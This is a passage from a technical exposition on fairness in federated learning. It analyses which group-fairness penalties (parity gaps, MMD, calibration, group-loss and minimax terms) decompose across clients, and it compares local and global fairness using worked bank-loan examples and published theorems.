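The argument uses three facts about the penalty: it is never negative, it is zero when the two groups have identical distributions, and it is positive for some pair $Q$, $R$ that the banks can swap. The penalty need not be positive for every pair of different distributions. For example, the squared gap in the table compares only averages, and it still fails the test.

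The signed gap passes, because swapping the groups reverses its sign. In the table, $0.6 + (-0.6)$ equals $0 + 0$. The women's average also passes, since $0.8 + 0.2 = 0.5 + 0.5$. But the signed gap is useless as a penalty, because minimising it would move the gap from $0$ towards $-0.6$ and beyond, in favour of men. A penalty needs its minimum at equality, and with that minimum the two unfair cases can no longer cancel.

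Even the signed gap can be split across clients only if the total numbers of women and men are fixed. Suppose the model approves every woman at Bank 1 and none at Bank 2. Suppose also that Bank 1 has either 10 or 90 female applicants, and Bank 2 has either 10 or 30.

| Women at Bank 1 | Women at Bank 2 | Pooled approval rate for women |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 30 | 75% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
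| 90 | 10 | 90% |

The first two rates add up to 125% and the last two to 115%. A bank cannot compute its contribution to the pooled rate without knowing the total number of women. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) therefore has the server collect the group totals before training and send them to all clients. Each client can then calculate its own part of the signed gap.

This also explains a remark by Rychener and colleagues that seems to contradict the four cases. They describe some fairness notions based on expectations as "inherently client-decomposable". One of their two examples, *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (Hu, Wu and Smith, 2022), sets an upper limit on each group's average loss instead of comparing groups. A group's average loss splits across clients once they know the group's total size, but a penalty on exceeding the limit does not. If the women's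 column of the first table is read as average losses and the limit is 0.5, the excess is 0.3 when both banks hold $a$ and zero in the other three cases, so the diagonals sum to 0.3 and 0. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the nonlinear part to the server, which collects each client's share of the group losses, raises the weight of any group above the limit and sends the new weights back. For fixed weights, the clients' terms add up.

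The other method, *FedFair* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), limits the absolute value of the clients' average signed gap. Here too the clients' gaps add up, and the server handles the absolute value through two weights that it updates in every iteration.

### What remains possible

The impossibility result applies to functions that must work for all datasets. If Bank 2's data were known and never changed, Bank 1 could use the whole pooled penalty as its own term.

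Clients can also exchange summaries during training. Suppose the server sends both banks the current signed gap $G$. Let $u_k$ be half the difference between the women's and men's averages at bank $k$, which is $+0.3$ for dataset $a$ and $-0.3$ for $b$. Then $G = u_1 + u_2$, and the terms $G u_1$ and $G u_2$ add up to $G^2$, the pooled penalty. The four-case argument no longer applies, because Bank 1's term depends on Bank 2's data. With dataset $a$, Bank 1 computes $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$ if Bank 2 also holds $a$, but $0 \times 0.3 = 0$ if Bank 2 holds $b$. Sharing this one number is enough here, though the server has to update it whenever the model changes. Rychener and colleagues likewise note that their algorithm does not contradict Proposition 3.1, because each client's term uses a sample of predictions from all clients.

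Another way to avoid the problem is to restrict which datasets can occur. The test needs all four corners of the rectangle, and some assumptions rule out the mixed corners, where one bank holds $a$ and the other holds $b$. Chu and colleagues assume that all clients draw their records independently from one common distribution. Apart from chance differences, both banks then hold $a$ or both hold $b$, and the average of their local penalties is correct in either case.

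Chance differences still matter when clients have little data. Chu and colleagues divided the Adult income dataset at random among 50 clients and trained a logistic regression, once with a separate limit on each client's gap and once with a single limit on the average signed gap. After they tuned each version for the best balance of accuracy and fairness, the equal-opportunity gap on test data was 0.03 with the single limit and 0.14 with separate limits. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 83% and 84% respectively.

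Knowing which group the model favours may also help. If no bank's model ever favours men and the shares are balanced, the absolute gap equals the signed gap, so it splits. The squared gap still does not split. Suppose two equally large banks can each have a gap of 0.1 or 0.3. The squared overall gap is 0.01 if both have 0.1, 0.09 if both have 0.3, and 0.04 in either mixed case. The diagonals therefore sum to $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$ and $0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08$, but they would have to be equal for the squared gap to split.

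Finally, clients may settle for an approximation, but the same four cases limit how good it can be. In the first table, the diagonal totals of the true penalty differ by 0.72, while those of any sum of client terms are equal. The errors in the four cases must account for that difference, so at least one must be 0.18 or more. Only a sum that equals 0.18 in every case keeps all four errors down to 0.18, and it cannot distinguish fair cases from unfair ones. The average of the local penalties is 0.36 in every case, which is exact when the banks hold the same type of dataset and 0.36 too high when they do not.

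## Where do clients interact in common penalties, and which fairness terms split?

The four-case argument proves that clients interact in a pooled penalty, but it doesn't show which part of the formula makes them interact. In the common penalties, it is usually a single outer operation, such as a square, an absolute value or a maximum, applied to an expression that does split across clients.

### The parity gap, its absolute value and its square

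Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the total numbers of women and men at all banks, and let $c_k^0$ and $c_k^1$ be the numbers of women and men whom the model approves at bank $k$. The signed parity gap is

$$G = \sum_k G_k, \qquad G_k = \frac{c_k^0}{N_0} - \frac{c_k^1}{N_1}.$$

The contribution $G_k$ equals $\omega_k^0 r_k^0 - \omega_k^1 r_k^1$, the share-weighted difference from the identity above. Bank $k$ can compute it alone once it knows the two totals, which stay the same throughout training. A bank with only male customers contributes $-c_k^1/N_1$. Because approval counts change in jumps and have no useful gradient, Wang and colleagues replace each count with the sum of the model's scores, which also splits across banks because it is a sum over records.

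In the admissions table, the contributions are again $+0.16$ for department A and $-0.64$ for department B. Squaring the gap gives

$$G^2 = \sum_k G_k^2 + \sum_{k \neq l} G_k G_l.$$

Each department can compute its own square, and the two squares add up to $0.0256 + 0.4096 = 0.4352$, but the squared gap is $0.48^2 = 0.2304$. The difference is $2 \times 0.16 \times (-0.64) = -0.2048$, which requires a number from each department.

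The absolute value couples clients more weakly. Since $|G| = s\sum_k G_k$, where $s$ is $+1$ if the model favours women overall and $-1$ if it favours men, a bank needs only $s$ from outside. But $s$ can reverse the direction in which the bank should change its model. Suppose $G_1 = +0.10$. If $G_2 = -0.08$, the pooled gap is $+0.02$, and Bank 1 should lower women's approval rate relative to men's. If $G_2 = -0.12$ instead, the pooled gap is $-0.02$, and Bank 1 should raise it.

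For the square, a bank also needs the size of $G$, because the gradient is $2G\sum_k \nabla G_k$. Both cases follow from Theorem 5.1 of Wang and colleagues, in which the gradient of a penalty on the gap is the sum of the clients' gradients $\nabla G_k$ times a factor that is the same for all clients.

*Enforcing fairness in private federated learning* (2021) points out that an earlier algorithm by Tran and colleagues leaves out the sign by replacing the gradient of an absolute difference with the absolute value of a difference between gradients. In a model with one parameter, that absolute value is never negative, so gradient descent can only lower the parameter, whichever group is worse off. If closing the gap requires raising the parameter, the step widens the gap instead.

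### MMD compares every client with every other

The parity gap compares two numbers, whereas the MMD compares two whole distributions of scores, using a kernel $\kappa(x,y)$ for the similarity of two scores. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the scores of two women drawn independently from the pooled data, and $T$ and $T'$ those of two men. In the definition that Rychener and colleagues use, the squared MMD is

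$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(S,S') + \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(T,T') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(S,T).$$

This is the average similarity between two women, plus that between two men, minus twice that between a woman and a man. If women and men have the same score distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. For finite samples, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives an estimate that averages over pairs of different records.

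The two people in a pair can come from different clients. Let $S_k$ and $T_k$ be the scores of a random woman and a random man at client $k$, with a prime again marking an independent draw. Sorting the pairs by client gives $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \sum_k\sum_l B_{kl}$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
B_{kl} ={}& \omega_k^0\omega_l^0\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(S_k,S_l') + \omega_k^1\omega_l^1\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(T_k,T_l') \\
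&- \omega_k^0\omega_l^1\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(S_k,T_l') - \omega_k^1\omega_l^0\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(T_k,S_l').
\end{aligned}$$

With 10 clients there are 100 ordered blocks. Ten of them use one client's data, and the other 90 compare data held by two different clients. These 90 are 45 comparisons counted twice, since $B_{kl} = B_{lk}$. If all ten clients have the same size and distributions, the blocks are equal, so 90% of the penalty's value comes from comparisons that no client can make alone. With 1,000 such clients, the figure is 99.9%.

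The two banks with swapped normal distributions show how the blocks can cancel. Under the kernel $e^{-(x-y)^2/2}$, the average similarity is 0.577 for two scores from the same normal distribution and 0.489 for one score from each. Every share is one half, so every product of shares is one quarter:

- within a bank: $\tfrac14(0.577 + 0.577 - 2 \times 0.489) = +0.044$
- between the banks: $\tfrac14(0.489 + 0.489 - 2 \times 0.577) = -0.044$

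There are two blocks of each kind, so the total is zero. Without the blocks between the banks, the total would be about 0.09, even though the pooled distributions are identical.

These blocks are a more general form of the products $G_kG_l$. With the kernel $\kappa(x,y) = xy$, the formula for $B_{kl}$ factors into exactly such a product, with average scores in place of approval rates. The MMD is then just the difference between the groups' average scores. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) gives this linear kernel as an example of one too weak to tell all distributions apart. With a Gaussian kernel, such as the one in the bank example, each client contributes a curve instead of a number:

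$$g_k(z) = \omega_k^0\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(S_k,z) - \omega_k^1\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(T_k,z).$$

If all clients hold equal shares of both groups, a client's curve is high at scores $z$ around which its women cluster more than its men, and low where the men cluster more. The curves add up across clients. Clients interact only in the last step, which measures the squared length of the total curve in the kernel's function space. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) describes the MMD as a distance between two averaged curves, one for each distribution.

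### Distances that search for a test function

The same review places the MMD in a larger family, the *integral probability metrics*. To define one, choose a set $\mathcal{F}$ of test functions of the score and take the largest difference in expectation between the two groups:

$$D = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(T)]\,\big|.$$

The functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space give the MMD. *Asymptotically Optimal One- and Two-Sample Testing with Kernels* (2019) notes that other sets of functions give the total variation distance and the Wasserstein distance. The set for total variation can be all functions with values between 0 and 1, and the set for Wasserstein can be all functions whose slope stays between -1 and 1.

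For any fixed $f$, the difference in expectation splits just as the signed parity gap does:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(S)] - \mathbb{E}[f(T)] = \sum_k \big(\omega_k^0\,\mathbb{E}[f(S_k)] - \omega_k^1\,\mathbb{E}[f(T_k)]\big).$$

But the function that maximises the difference depends on all clients' data. If the test functions are cut-off rules, equal to 1 for scores above the cut-off and 0 below it, then $D$ is the largest parity gap at any cut-off. Suppose two banks each hold half of the women and half of the men, and the possible scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

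| Cut-off | Bank 1: women, men above it | Gap | Bank 2: women, men above it | Gap | Pooled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90%, 40% | +50 | 80%, 80% | 0 | +25 |
| 0.5 | 60%, 20% | +40 | 70%, 30% | +40 | +40 |
| 0.7 | 20%, 20% | 0 | 60%, 10% | +50 | +25 |

Bank 1's largest gap is at 0.3 and Bank 2's is at 0.7, but the largest pooled gap is at 0.5. If each bank uses its own worst cut-off, the gaps average 50 percentage points, while the pooled distance is 40. When the shares are balanced, this average never underestimates the pooled distance, because no single function can give a client a larger difference than that client's own maximum. Bank 1 cannot work out the pooled cut-off from its own data, because it also depends on Bank 2's data. If Bank 2 treated women and men alike at every cut-off, the largest pooled gap would move to 0.3.

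For scores between 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is the absolute parity gap averaged over all cut-offs. In the table it is $0.2 \times (0.25 + 0.40 + 0.25) = 0.18$ for the pooled data, and also 0.18 at each bank. The local distances average to the pooled distance here because no cut-off at either bank favours men, so taking absolute values doesn't change the gaps. If we swap women and men at Bank 2, its gaps become 0, −40 and −50 points, and the pooled gaps become +25, 0 and −25. The pooled distance falls to 0.10, but the local distances still average 0.18.

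MMD has a practical advantage within this family because its maximising function has a simple formula, the total curve $\sum_k g_k$ scaled to length 1. Clients can therefore estimate it by pooling a sample of scores. Rychener and colleagues build their training algorithm on such an estimate.

### Calibration has denominators that move

All the terms so far have fixed denominators. Wang and colleagues call a fairness metric *proper* if its denominators do not depend on the model. Statistical parity divides by the numbers of women and men, and equal opportunity divides by the numbers of women and men who repay. Both are proper because the model does not change these counts. Calibration is not proper, because it compares repayment rates among approved applicants and so divides by the numbers of approved women and men, which change with the model.

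Suppose Bank 1 approves 40 women, of whom 30 repay, and Bank 2 approves 10 women, of whom 5 repay. The pooled repayment rate among approved women is $35/50 = 70\%$, of which Bank 1 contributes $30/50$, or 60 percentage points. A training step then changes the model so that Bank 2 approves 50 women, of whom 25 repay, while Bank 1's decisions stay the same. The pooled rate falls to $55/90 \approx 61\%$, and Bank 1's contribution falls to $30/90$, or about 33 points, even though the repayment rate is still 75% at Bank 1 and 50% at Bank 2.

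Knowing the group totals is therefore not enough to split even the signed calibration gap. Wang and colleagues list the extension of their results to calibration as an open problem. The quotient rule shows what a client would need. Let $b_k$ be the number of approved women at client $k$, $a_k$ the number of these who repay, $b = \sum_k b_k$ and $R = \sum_k a_k / b$. With smooth substitutes for the counts,

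$$\nabla R = \frac{1}{b}\sum_k\big(\nabla a_k - R\,\nabla b_k\big).$$

Client $k$ can compute its part of this gradient if it knows the current values of $b$ and $R$. With the corresponding two values for men, it can also compute its part of the gradient of the squared calibration gap. Calibration therefore requires four shared numbers that change with the model, while the squared parity gap requires one.

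### Group losses split, but choosing their weights does not

The group losses that Hu and colleagues limit split, as noted above, once clients know each group's size. With a limit $\zeta$, their criterion, *bounded group loss*, requires for group $a$ that

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{a,k} \le 0, \qquad r_{a,k} = \frac{1}{N_a}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{group } a \text{ at client } k} \ell_i \;-\; \frac{\zeta}{K}.$$

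The term $\zeta/K$ divides the limit evenly among the clients only for bookkeeping, so the sign of a single $r_{a,k}$ means little. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and there are 100 women, 90 at Bank 1 with an average loss of 0.4 and 10 at Bank 2 with an average loss of 0.9. Bank 1's term is $0.36 - 0.25 = +0.11$ and Bank 2's is $0.09 - 0.25 = -0.16$. Bank 2 looks better, even though the average loss for its women is more than twice that at Bank 1. The sum is $-0.05$, so the pooled loss of 0.45 is within the limit.

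Hu and colleagues also define a conditional version with a separate limit for each true outcome, such as one for applicants who repay and one for those who default. It splits in the same way once clients know how many members of each group have each outcome.

These terms split partly because they require less. A limit of 0.5 allows an average loss of 0.10 for men and 0.49 for women. Hu and colleagues see this as an advantage when one group is harder to predict, since a model may be able to equalise the losses only by doing worse for the other group. On a synthetic regression problem, they found that Chu and colleagues' method, which limits the difference in losses, gave both groups higher losses than bounded group loss did, with roughly the same gap between groups. But limiting each group's loss is not enough for a lender that has to offer equal approval rates.

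*Minimax group fairness* minimises the loss of the worst-off group. The maximum over groups couples clients because no client knows which group is worst off in the pooled data. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues, 2022) replaces the maximum with a weighted average of the group losses, $\sum_a \mu_a L^a$. The weights $\mu_a$ are non-negative, add up to 1 and are chosen to maximise the average. For fixed weights, the average splits across clients, with each client multiplying the loss of every person in group $a$ by $\mu_a$ divided by that group's fraction of all records. If women make up 20% of the records and men the rest, and both groups have weight one half, each woman counts 2.5 times and each man 0.625 times.

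To choose the weights, the server needs the group losses from all clients. Papadaki and colleagues prove that when every client takes one full gradient step per round and the server then updates the weights, this produces the same model as training on the pooled data, given the same starting point and learning rates. They also tested a version with a separate weight for each group at each client. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, with the ten classes as groups and equally many images of each class at every client, the two versions performed about equally well with 10 clients. With 40 clients, and so less data at each, the worst group's loss was 0.381 with separate weights and 0.351 with weights shared across clients.

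Sometimes a penalty looks like a client-wise decomposition without being one. Yue, Nouiehed and Al Kontar (2021), in *GIFAIR-FL*, penalise the absolute differences between all pairs of group losses. Their groups consist of whole clients, such as all phones in one region. They rewrite the objective as a weighted sum of client losses $F_k$:

$$\sum_k \Big(p_k + \frac{\lambda\, r_k}{m_k}\Big) F_k.$$

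Here $p_k$ is the client's fraction of all records, $m_k$ is the number of clients in its group, and $r_k$ is the number of groups with a lower loss than the client's group minus the number with a higher loss. Clients interact through $r_k$, which depends on the ranking of all the groups. With four groups whose losses are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the values of $r_k$ are 3, 1, −1 and −3. If the second group's loss rises to 0.6, the first group's value drops from 3 to 1, even though its loss is still 0.5.

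The server therefore computes $r_k$ and keeps it fixed while the clients train. Yue and colleagues also cap $\lambda$ so that every weight stays positive. Above the cap, some clients in the group with the lowest loss would train to increase their own loss.

### A limit on the gap, with multipliers that all clients share

Instead of adding a penalty, developers can set a limit, $|G| \le \varepsilon$. This is equivalent to two constraints without an absolute value, $G - \varepsilon \le 0$ and $-G - \varepsilon \le 0$, and the left side of each is a sum over clients plus a constant. The standard method attaches a non-negative *Lagrange multiplier* to each constraint, a price for violating it. With multipliers $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$, the objective becomes

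$$\sum_k \big(\nu_k L_k + (\lambda_a - \lambda_b)\,G_k\big) - (\lambda_a + \lambda_b)\,\varepsilon.$$

For given multipliers, client $k$ can compute its term from its own data and the group totals. But all clients have to use the same multipliers, and the right values depend on the pooled gap. Each multiplier rises while the model violates the corresponding constraint and falls towards zero when the model satisfies it with slack.

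In the admissions example, $G = -0.48$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the model satisfies the first constraint and violates the second by 0.43, so $\lambda_b$ rises from zero while $\lambda_a$ stays at zero. Both departments then minimise $\nu_k L_k - \lambda_b G_k$, which favours raising women's acceptance rate relative to men's, even in department A, whose contribution is already $+0.16$.

The two weights in the method of Chu and colleagues are multipliers of this kind. The method limits the plain average of the clients' own gaps, so it doesn't need the group totals. If the two departments applied it to acceptance rates, the average gap would be zero, both multipliers could stay at zero, and the 48-point pooled gap would remain. The assumption that all clients' data come from one distribution rules out this case.

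One can also write the penalties themselves with a multiplier $s$:

$$|G| = \max_{-1\le s\le 1} sG, \qquad G^2 = \max_s\Big(sG - \frac{s^2}{4}\Big).$$

For a fixed $s$, both right-hand sides split across clients. The best $s$ is the sign of $G$ in the first case and $2G$ in the second, so computing it requires data from every client. The test function in an integral probability metric and the group weights in minimax fairness play the same role as $s$. These fairness terms differ in how much information clients must share before each can compute its own part of the gradient.

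| Fairness term | What clients must share besides the model and the fixed counts |
|---|---|
| Signed parity gap, group loss | nothing |
| Absolute parity gap | a sign |
| Squared parity gap | one number |
| Limit on the absolute gap | two multipliers |
| Minimax group loss | one weight per group |
| Pairwise loss gaps (Yue and colleagues) | the ranking of the groups |
| Squared calibration gap | two numbers per group |
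| Squared MMD | a curve over all scores |

Everything in the right-hand column changes as the model changes.

### Are fairness notions based on expectations decomposable?

Rychener and colleagues call some notions based on expectations "inherently client-decomposable". This is therefore accurate only for what is inside the penalty, or for the whole objective once clients share multipliers.

Rychener and colleagues also object that such notions can be too simple, because groups with equal averages can have different spreads. If women and men are swapped at Bank 2 in the cut-off table, the average score in the pooled data is 0.49 for both groups, but men's scores are more spread out. At a lenient cut-off of 0.3, the banks together approve 85% of women and 60% of men, while at a strict cut-off of 0.7 they approve 15% of women and 40% of men.

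A detailed comparison of two distributions can be split across clients, as a crude one can. In this example, the parity gaps at the three cut-offs, +25, 0 and −25 points, fully describe the difference between the two distributions, and each gap is a sum of client contributions. The clients interact only when someone turns the three gaps into a penalty, for instance by adding their squares. A cruder comparison only reduces what the clients have to share from three numbers to one.

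## When is the average of local penalties close to the pooled penalty?

When each client's share of all the women equals its share of all the men, the composition part of the pooled parity gap is zero. The average of the local penalties then differs from the pooled penalty only because of the outer operation, such as squaring, and one can calculate the difference exactly.

### Balanced shares

Let $g_k = r_k^0 - r_k^1$ be client $k$'s own parity gap. With balanced shares, both of a client's shares equal $\nu_k$, so the pooled gap is $G = \sum_k \nu_k g_k$. The variance of the clients' gaps around $G$ is

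$$\sum_k \nu_k (g_k - G)^2 = \sum_k \nu_k g_k^2 - 2G\sum_k \nu_k g_k + G^2 = \sum_k \nu_k g_k^2 - G^2.$$

The average squared local gap therefore exceeds the squared pooled gap by the variance of the local gaps. Suppose two equally large banks have gaps of 0.3 and −0.1. The pooled gap is their mean, 0.1, which squares to 0.01. The squared local gaps are 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.05. The difference of 0.04 is the variance, since each gap lies 0.2 away from the mean.

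A variance cannot be negative, so the average of the local penalties is an upper bound on the pooled penalty. If that average is 0.0025 or less, the pooled gap is at most 5 percentage points. But the average is too strict as a training penalty, because it equals the pooled penalty plus a penalty on differences between the clients' gaps. A model with gaps of 0.3 and −0.3 at two banks has an average local penalty of 0.09, while a model with a gap of 0.1 at both banks has one of 0.01. Training on local penalties therefore favours the second model, although only the first is globally fair.

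The relative error can also grow as the model becomes fairer. If the clients' gaps have a standard deviation of 0.02 and the pooled gap is 0.10, the average local penalty is 0.0104, only 4% above the pooled penalty. If training then lowers the pooled gap to 0.01 but leaves the standard deviation unchanged, the average is 0.0005, five times the pooled penalty of 0.0001.

Some of the spread is due to chance. If a client has $n$ women and $n$ men, and the model approves each with probability $p$, the variance of the client's gap is $2p(1-p)/n$. For $p = 0.5$ and $n = 50$, that is 0.01. With many such clients, the average local penalty is about 0.01 even though the model treats women and men alike. A real gap of 10 points at every client would produce the same penalty. With 5,000 women and 5,000 men per client, the average penalty from chance alone is about 0.0001.

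The variance formula also holds for the squared MMD if we replace each client's gap with the curve $\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(S_k,z) - \mathbb{E}\,\kappa(T_k,z)$ and squares with squared lengths. The two banks with swapped normal distributions have exactly opposite curves, so the pooled curve is zero and the average local penalty of 0.18 is entirely variance.

The two penalties agree more easily when they use absolute gaps. Let $P$ be the $\nu_k$-weighted sum of the positive gaps, and $N$ the weighted sum of the sizes of the negative ones. The average absolute local gap is $P + N$ and the absolute pooled gap is $|P - N|$, so they differ by twice the smaller of $P$ and $N$. They are equal if no two clients' gaps have opposite signs, however much the gaps vary in size. For the gaps of 0.3 and −0.1, $P = 0.15$ and $N = 0.05$, so the average is 0.20 and the pooled gap is 0.10. *Improving Fairness via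 Federated Learning* (2021) uses the same two quantities to analyze two equal clients, where local disparity is the absolute value of a client's gap and the pooled gap is the plain average of the signed gaps.

### Unbalanced shares

If the shares differ, substituting $r_k^0 = r_k^1 + g_k$ into the pooled gap gives

$$G = \sum_k \omega_k^0\, g_k + \sum_k (\omega_k^0 - \omega_k^1)\, r_k^1.$$

The first sum is a weighted average of the local gaps. The second depends on how unevenly the groups are spread over the clients, and Wang and colleagues limit its size with a *heterogeneity coefficient*:

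$$\beta = \max_k \left| \frac{b_k/d_k}{b/d} - 1 \right|.$$

For statistical parity, $b_k$ and $d_k$ are the fractions of women and men among client $k$'s records, and $b$ and $d$ are the same fractions in the pooled data, so the coefficient $\beta$ compares each client's ratio of women to men with the overall ratio. The quotient in $\beta$ equals $\omega_k^0/\omega_k^1$, so $\beta$ is zero exactly when the shares are balanced.

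Their Theorem 4.6 concerns proper metrics, whose denominators do not depend on the model. If no client's absolute gap exceeds $\alpha$, then $|G| \le \alpha + \beta$.

1. The weights $\omega_k^0$ add up to one, so the first sum lies between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$.
2. Each difference $\omega_k^0 - \omega_k^1$ equals $\omega_k^1(\omega_k^0/\omega_k^1 - 1)$, so its absolute value is at most $\beta\,\omega_k^1$.
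3. The absolute value of the second sum is therefore at most $\beta \sum_k \omega_k^1 r_k^1$, which is $\beta$ times the men's pooled approval rate.
4. An approval rate is at most one.

Stopping after step 3 gives a sharper bound, $\alpha$ plus $\beta$ times the men's approval rate. If the banks approve only 10% of men, unequal shares can add at most $0.1\beta$ to the gap.

Step 1 also works if we replace $\alpha$, the gap of the worst client, with the average absolute gap $\sum_k \omega_k^0 |g_k|$. The pooled gap then exceeds this average by at most $\beta$. If all the local gaps have the same sign, the pooled gap is also at most $\beta$ below the average. If they have different signs, it can be much further below, because local gaps can cancel even when $\beta = 0$.

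The coefficient $\beta$ in Wang and colleagues' theorem depends only on the ratio of the groups. They describe the theorem as covering clients whose data come from nearly the same distribution, but its condition is much weaker. For example, one bank may serve surgeons and another students, with very different approval rates. If both have the same ratio of women to men, $\beta$ is zero, and a locally fair model is globally fair.

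Like the shares, $\beta$ depends on the criterion. In the earlier example, Bank 1 has half of all women and half of all men, so $\beta$ is 0 for statistical parity. But it has three quarters of the repaying women and half of the repaying men, so $\beta$ is 0.5 for equal opportunity.

The bound is often loose. Suppose one bank has 55 women and 45 men and another has 45 women and 55 men. Then $\beta = 0.55/0.45 - 1 \approx 0.22$. If the model is locally fair, with approval rates $m_1$ and $m_2$ at the two banks, the pooled gap is $(0.55 - 0.45)(m_1 - m_2)$. Its absolute value is largest, at 0.10, when one bank approves everyone and the other approves no one. For any number of clients, the largest possible absolute gap under local fairness is $\tfrac12\sum_k|\omega_k^0 - \omega_k^1|$.

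| Women and men at Bank 1 (reversed at Bank 2) | $\beta$ | Largest pooled gap of a locally fair model |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 55, 45 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 60, 40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 67, 33 | about 1 | about 0.33 |
| 90, 10 | 8 | 0.80 |

The last row has the same group sizes as the admissions table. Its bound of 8 is useless because a gap can never exceed 1. The bound already becomes useless at a split of two to one.

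A tiny client can also inflate $\beta$, because $\beta$ is a maximum over clients. Suppose a small bank has 1% of all women and 4% of all men, and a large bank has the rest. A locally fair model then has a pooled gap of at most 3 percentage points, but $\beta$ is 0.75. Relabeling men as group 0 raises $\beta$ to 3. Both values give valid bounds, so one should use the smaller.

### Moving approvals between clients

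In the decomposition by Hamman and Dutta, the pooled penalty $I(A;\hat Y)$ is unique plus redundant disparity, and the average local penalty $I(A;\hat Y\mid S)$ is unique plus masked disparity. To calculate the three terms they use a definition of unique information that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014:

$$\text{unique} = \min_Q\; I_Q(A;\hat Y\mid S).$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all joint distributions of group, decision and client that keep each group's overall approval rate and each client's numbers of women and men. These distributions differ only in how each group's approvals are divided among the clients. Unique disparity is the lowest average local penalty among them. Redundant disparity is the pooled penalty minus this minimum, and masked disparity is the actual average local penalty minus this minimum.

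The minimum can never exceed the pooled penalty. Let $Q_0$ be the distribution in which each group's approval rate is the same at every client. Under $Q_0$, the decision and the client are independent within each group, so the pooled penalty minus the average local penalty equals $I_{Q_0}(\hat Y;S)$. Mutual information is never negative, so the average local penalty under $Q_0$ is at most the pooled penalty.

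In each of Hamman and Dutta's three loan examples, two clients of equal size together have as many women as men, so the uncertainty about an applicant's gender is one bit.

| Whom the model approves | Pooled | Average local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only men, at both clients with equal gender mix | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone at the client with 90% men, no one at the client with 90% women | 0.53 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | 0 |
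| Only men at one client and only women at the other, with equal gender mix | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first example, all men and no women get a loan, so a decision reveals the applicant's group whether or not one knows the client. Approvals therefore cannot be moved between clients, and the whole bit of information that the decision gives about the group is unique.

In the second, an approved applicant is a man with probability 0.9. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the group, so the decision gives $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about it. The average local penalty is zero, so the minimum is also zero, and the whole pooled penalty is redundant.

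In the third case, half the women and half the men get loans overall. Approving half of each group at every client would keep these overall rates and bring the local penalties to zero, so the entire average local penalty is masked.

### Does one kind of fairness imply the other?

Hamman and Dutta's theorems follow quickly because none of the three terms can be negative. If the average local penalty is zero, unique and masked disparity are both zero, so the pooled penalty equals redundant disparity and is positive whenever redundant disparity is positive (Theorem 1). If the pooled penalty is zero, the average local penalty equals masked disparity and is positive whenever masked disparity is positive (Theorem 2).

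Theorem 3 states that local fairness brings about global fairness if and only if redundant disparity is zero. This is close to a restatement, because redundant disparity equals the pooled penalty once the model is locally fair. The theorem's sufficient condition, that every client has the same gender mix, is more useful because a developer can check it before training. The information that a client's identity gives about the group, $I(A;S)$, is then zero, and redundant disparity can never exceed it. With balanced shares, the average local penalty exceeds the pooled penalty by masked disparity, which takes the place of the variance in the formula for squared gaps.

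Balanced shares are also necessary for local fairness to guarantee global fairness for every model. If the shares are unbalanced, a model can approve everyone at the clients that hold a larger share of the women than of the men, and no one elsewhere. This model is fair at each client but approves women at a higher rate overall. No condition on the shares is enough for global fairness to guarantee local fairness, because local gaps can cancel even when the shares are balanced.

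Theorem 4 is wrong as stated. According to the theorem, the average local penalty is below the pooled penalty if and only if masked disparity is zero. The proof establishes only one direction. Without masked disparity, the average local penalty equals unique disparity, which cannot exceed the pooled penalty. In fact, the average is no larger than the pooled penalty exactly when masked disparity is no larger than redundant disparity.

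The theorem also gives a sufficient condition for zero masked disparity, and this part is correct. The condition is that, given the decision, the client's identity provides no further information about the group. In a lending system, this means that women make up the same fraction of approved applicants at every bank, and that their fraction of rejected applicants is also the same at every bank. A globally fair model that meets this condition is also locally fair.

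Hamman and Dutta's Lemma 3 shows that redundant disparity is zero if the model approves the same fraction of applicants at every client and masked disparity is zero. Equal approval rates alone are not enough.

| | Women approved | Men approved | All approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 40 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 50 of 100 |
| Bank 2 | 0 of 10 | 50 of 90 | 50 of 100 |
| Total | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

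Each bank approves half its applicants, but the pooled approval rates are 40% for women and 60% for men. Approving 37.5% of everyone at Bank 1 and 62.5% of everyone at Bank 2 would give the same pooled rates with no local unfairness. Unique disparity is therefore zero, and all 0.03 bits of the pooled penalty are redundant disparity.

The example also shows that the terms can mislead. Both banks favour men, and their local penalties detect this unfairness, averaging 0.11 bits. But the definition classes none of it as unique, because the gender mix *could* account for the pooled gap, even though it does not here.

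Other definitions divide the information differently. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) compares several of them on an example in which two sources seem to give both shared and separate information about a target. Under Bertschinger and colleagues' definition, neither source has any unique information, while under three others, everything each source reveals on its own counts as unique. The choice of definition does not affect the pooled penalty, the average local penalty or their difference.

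### How far apart are the penalties on the Adult data?

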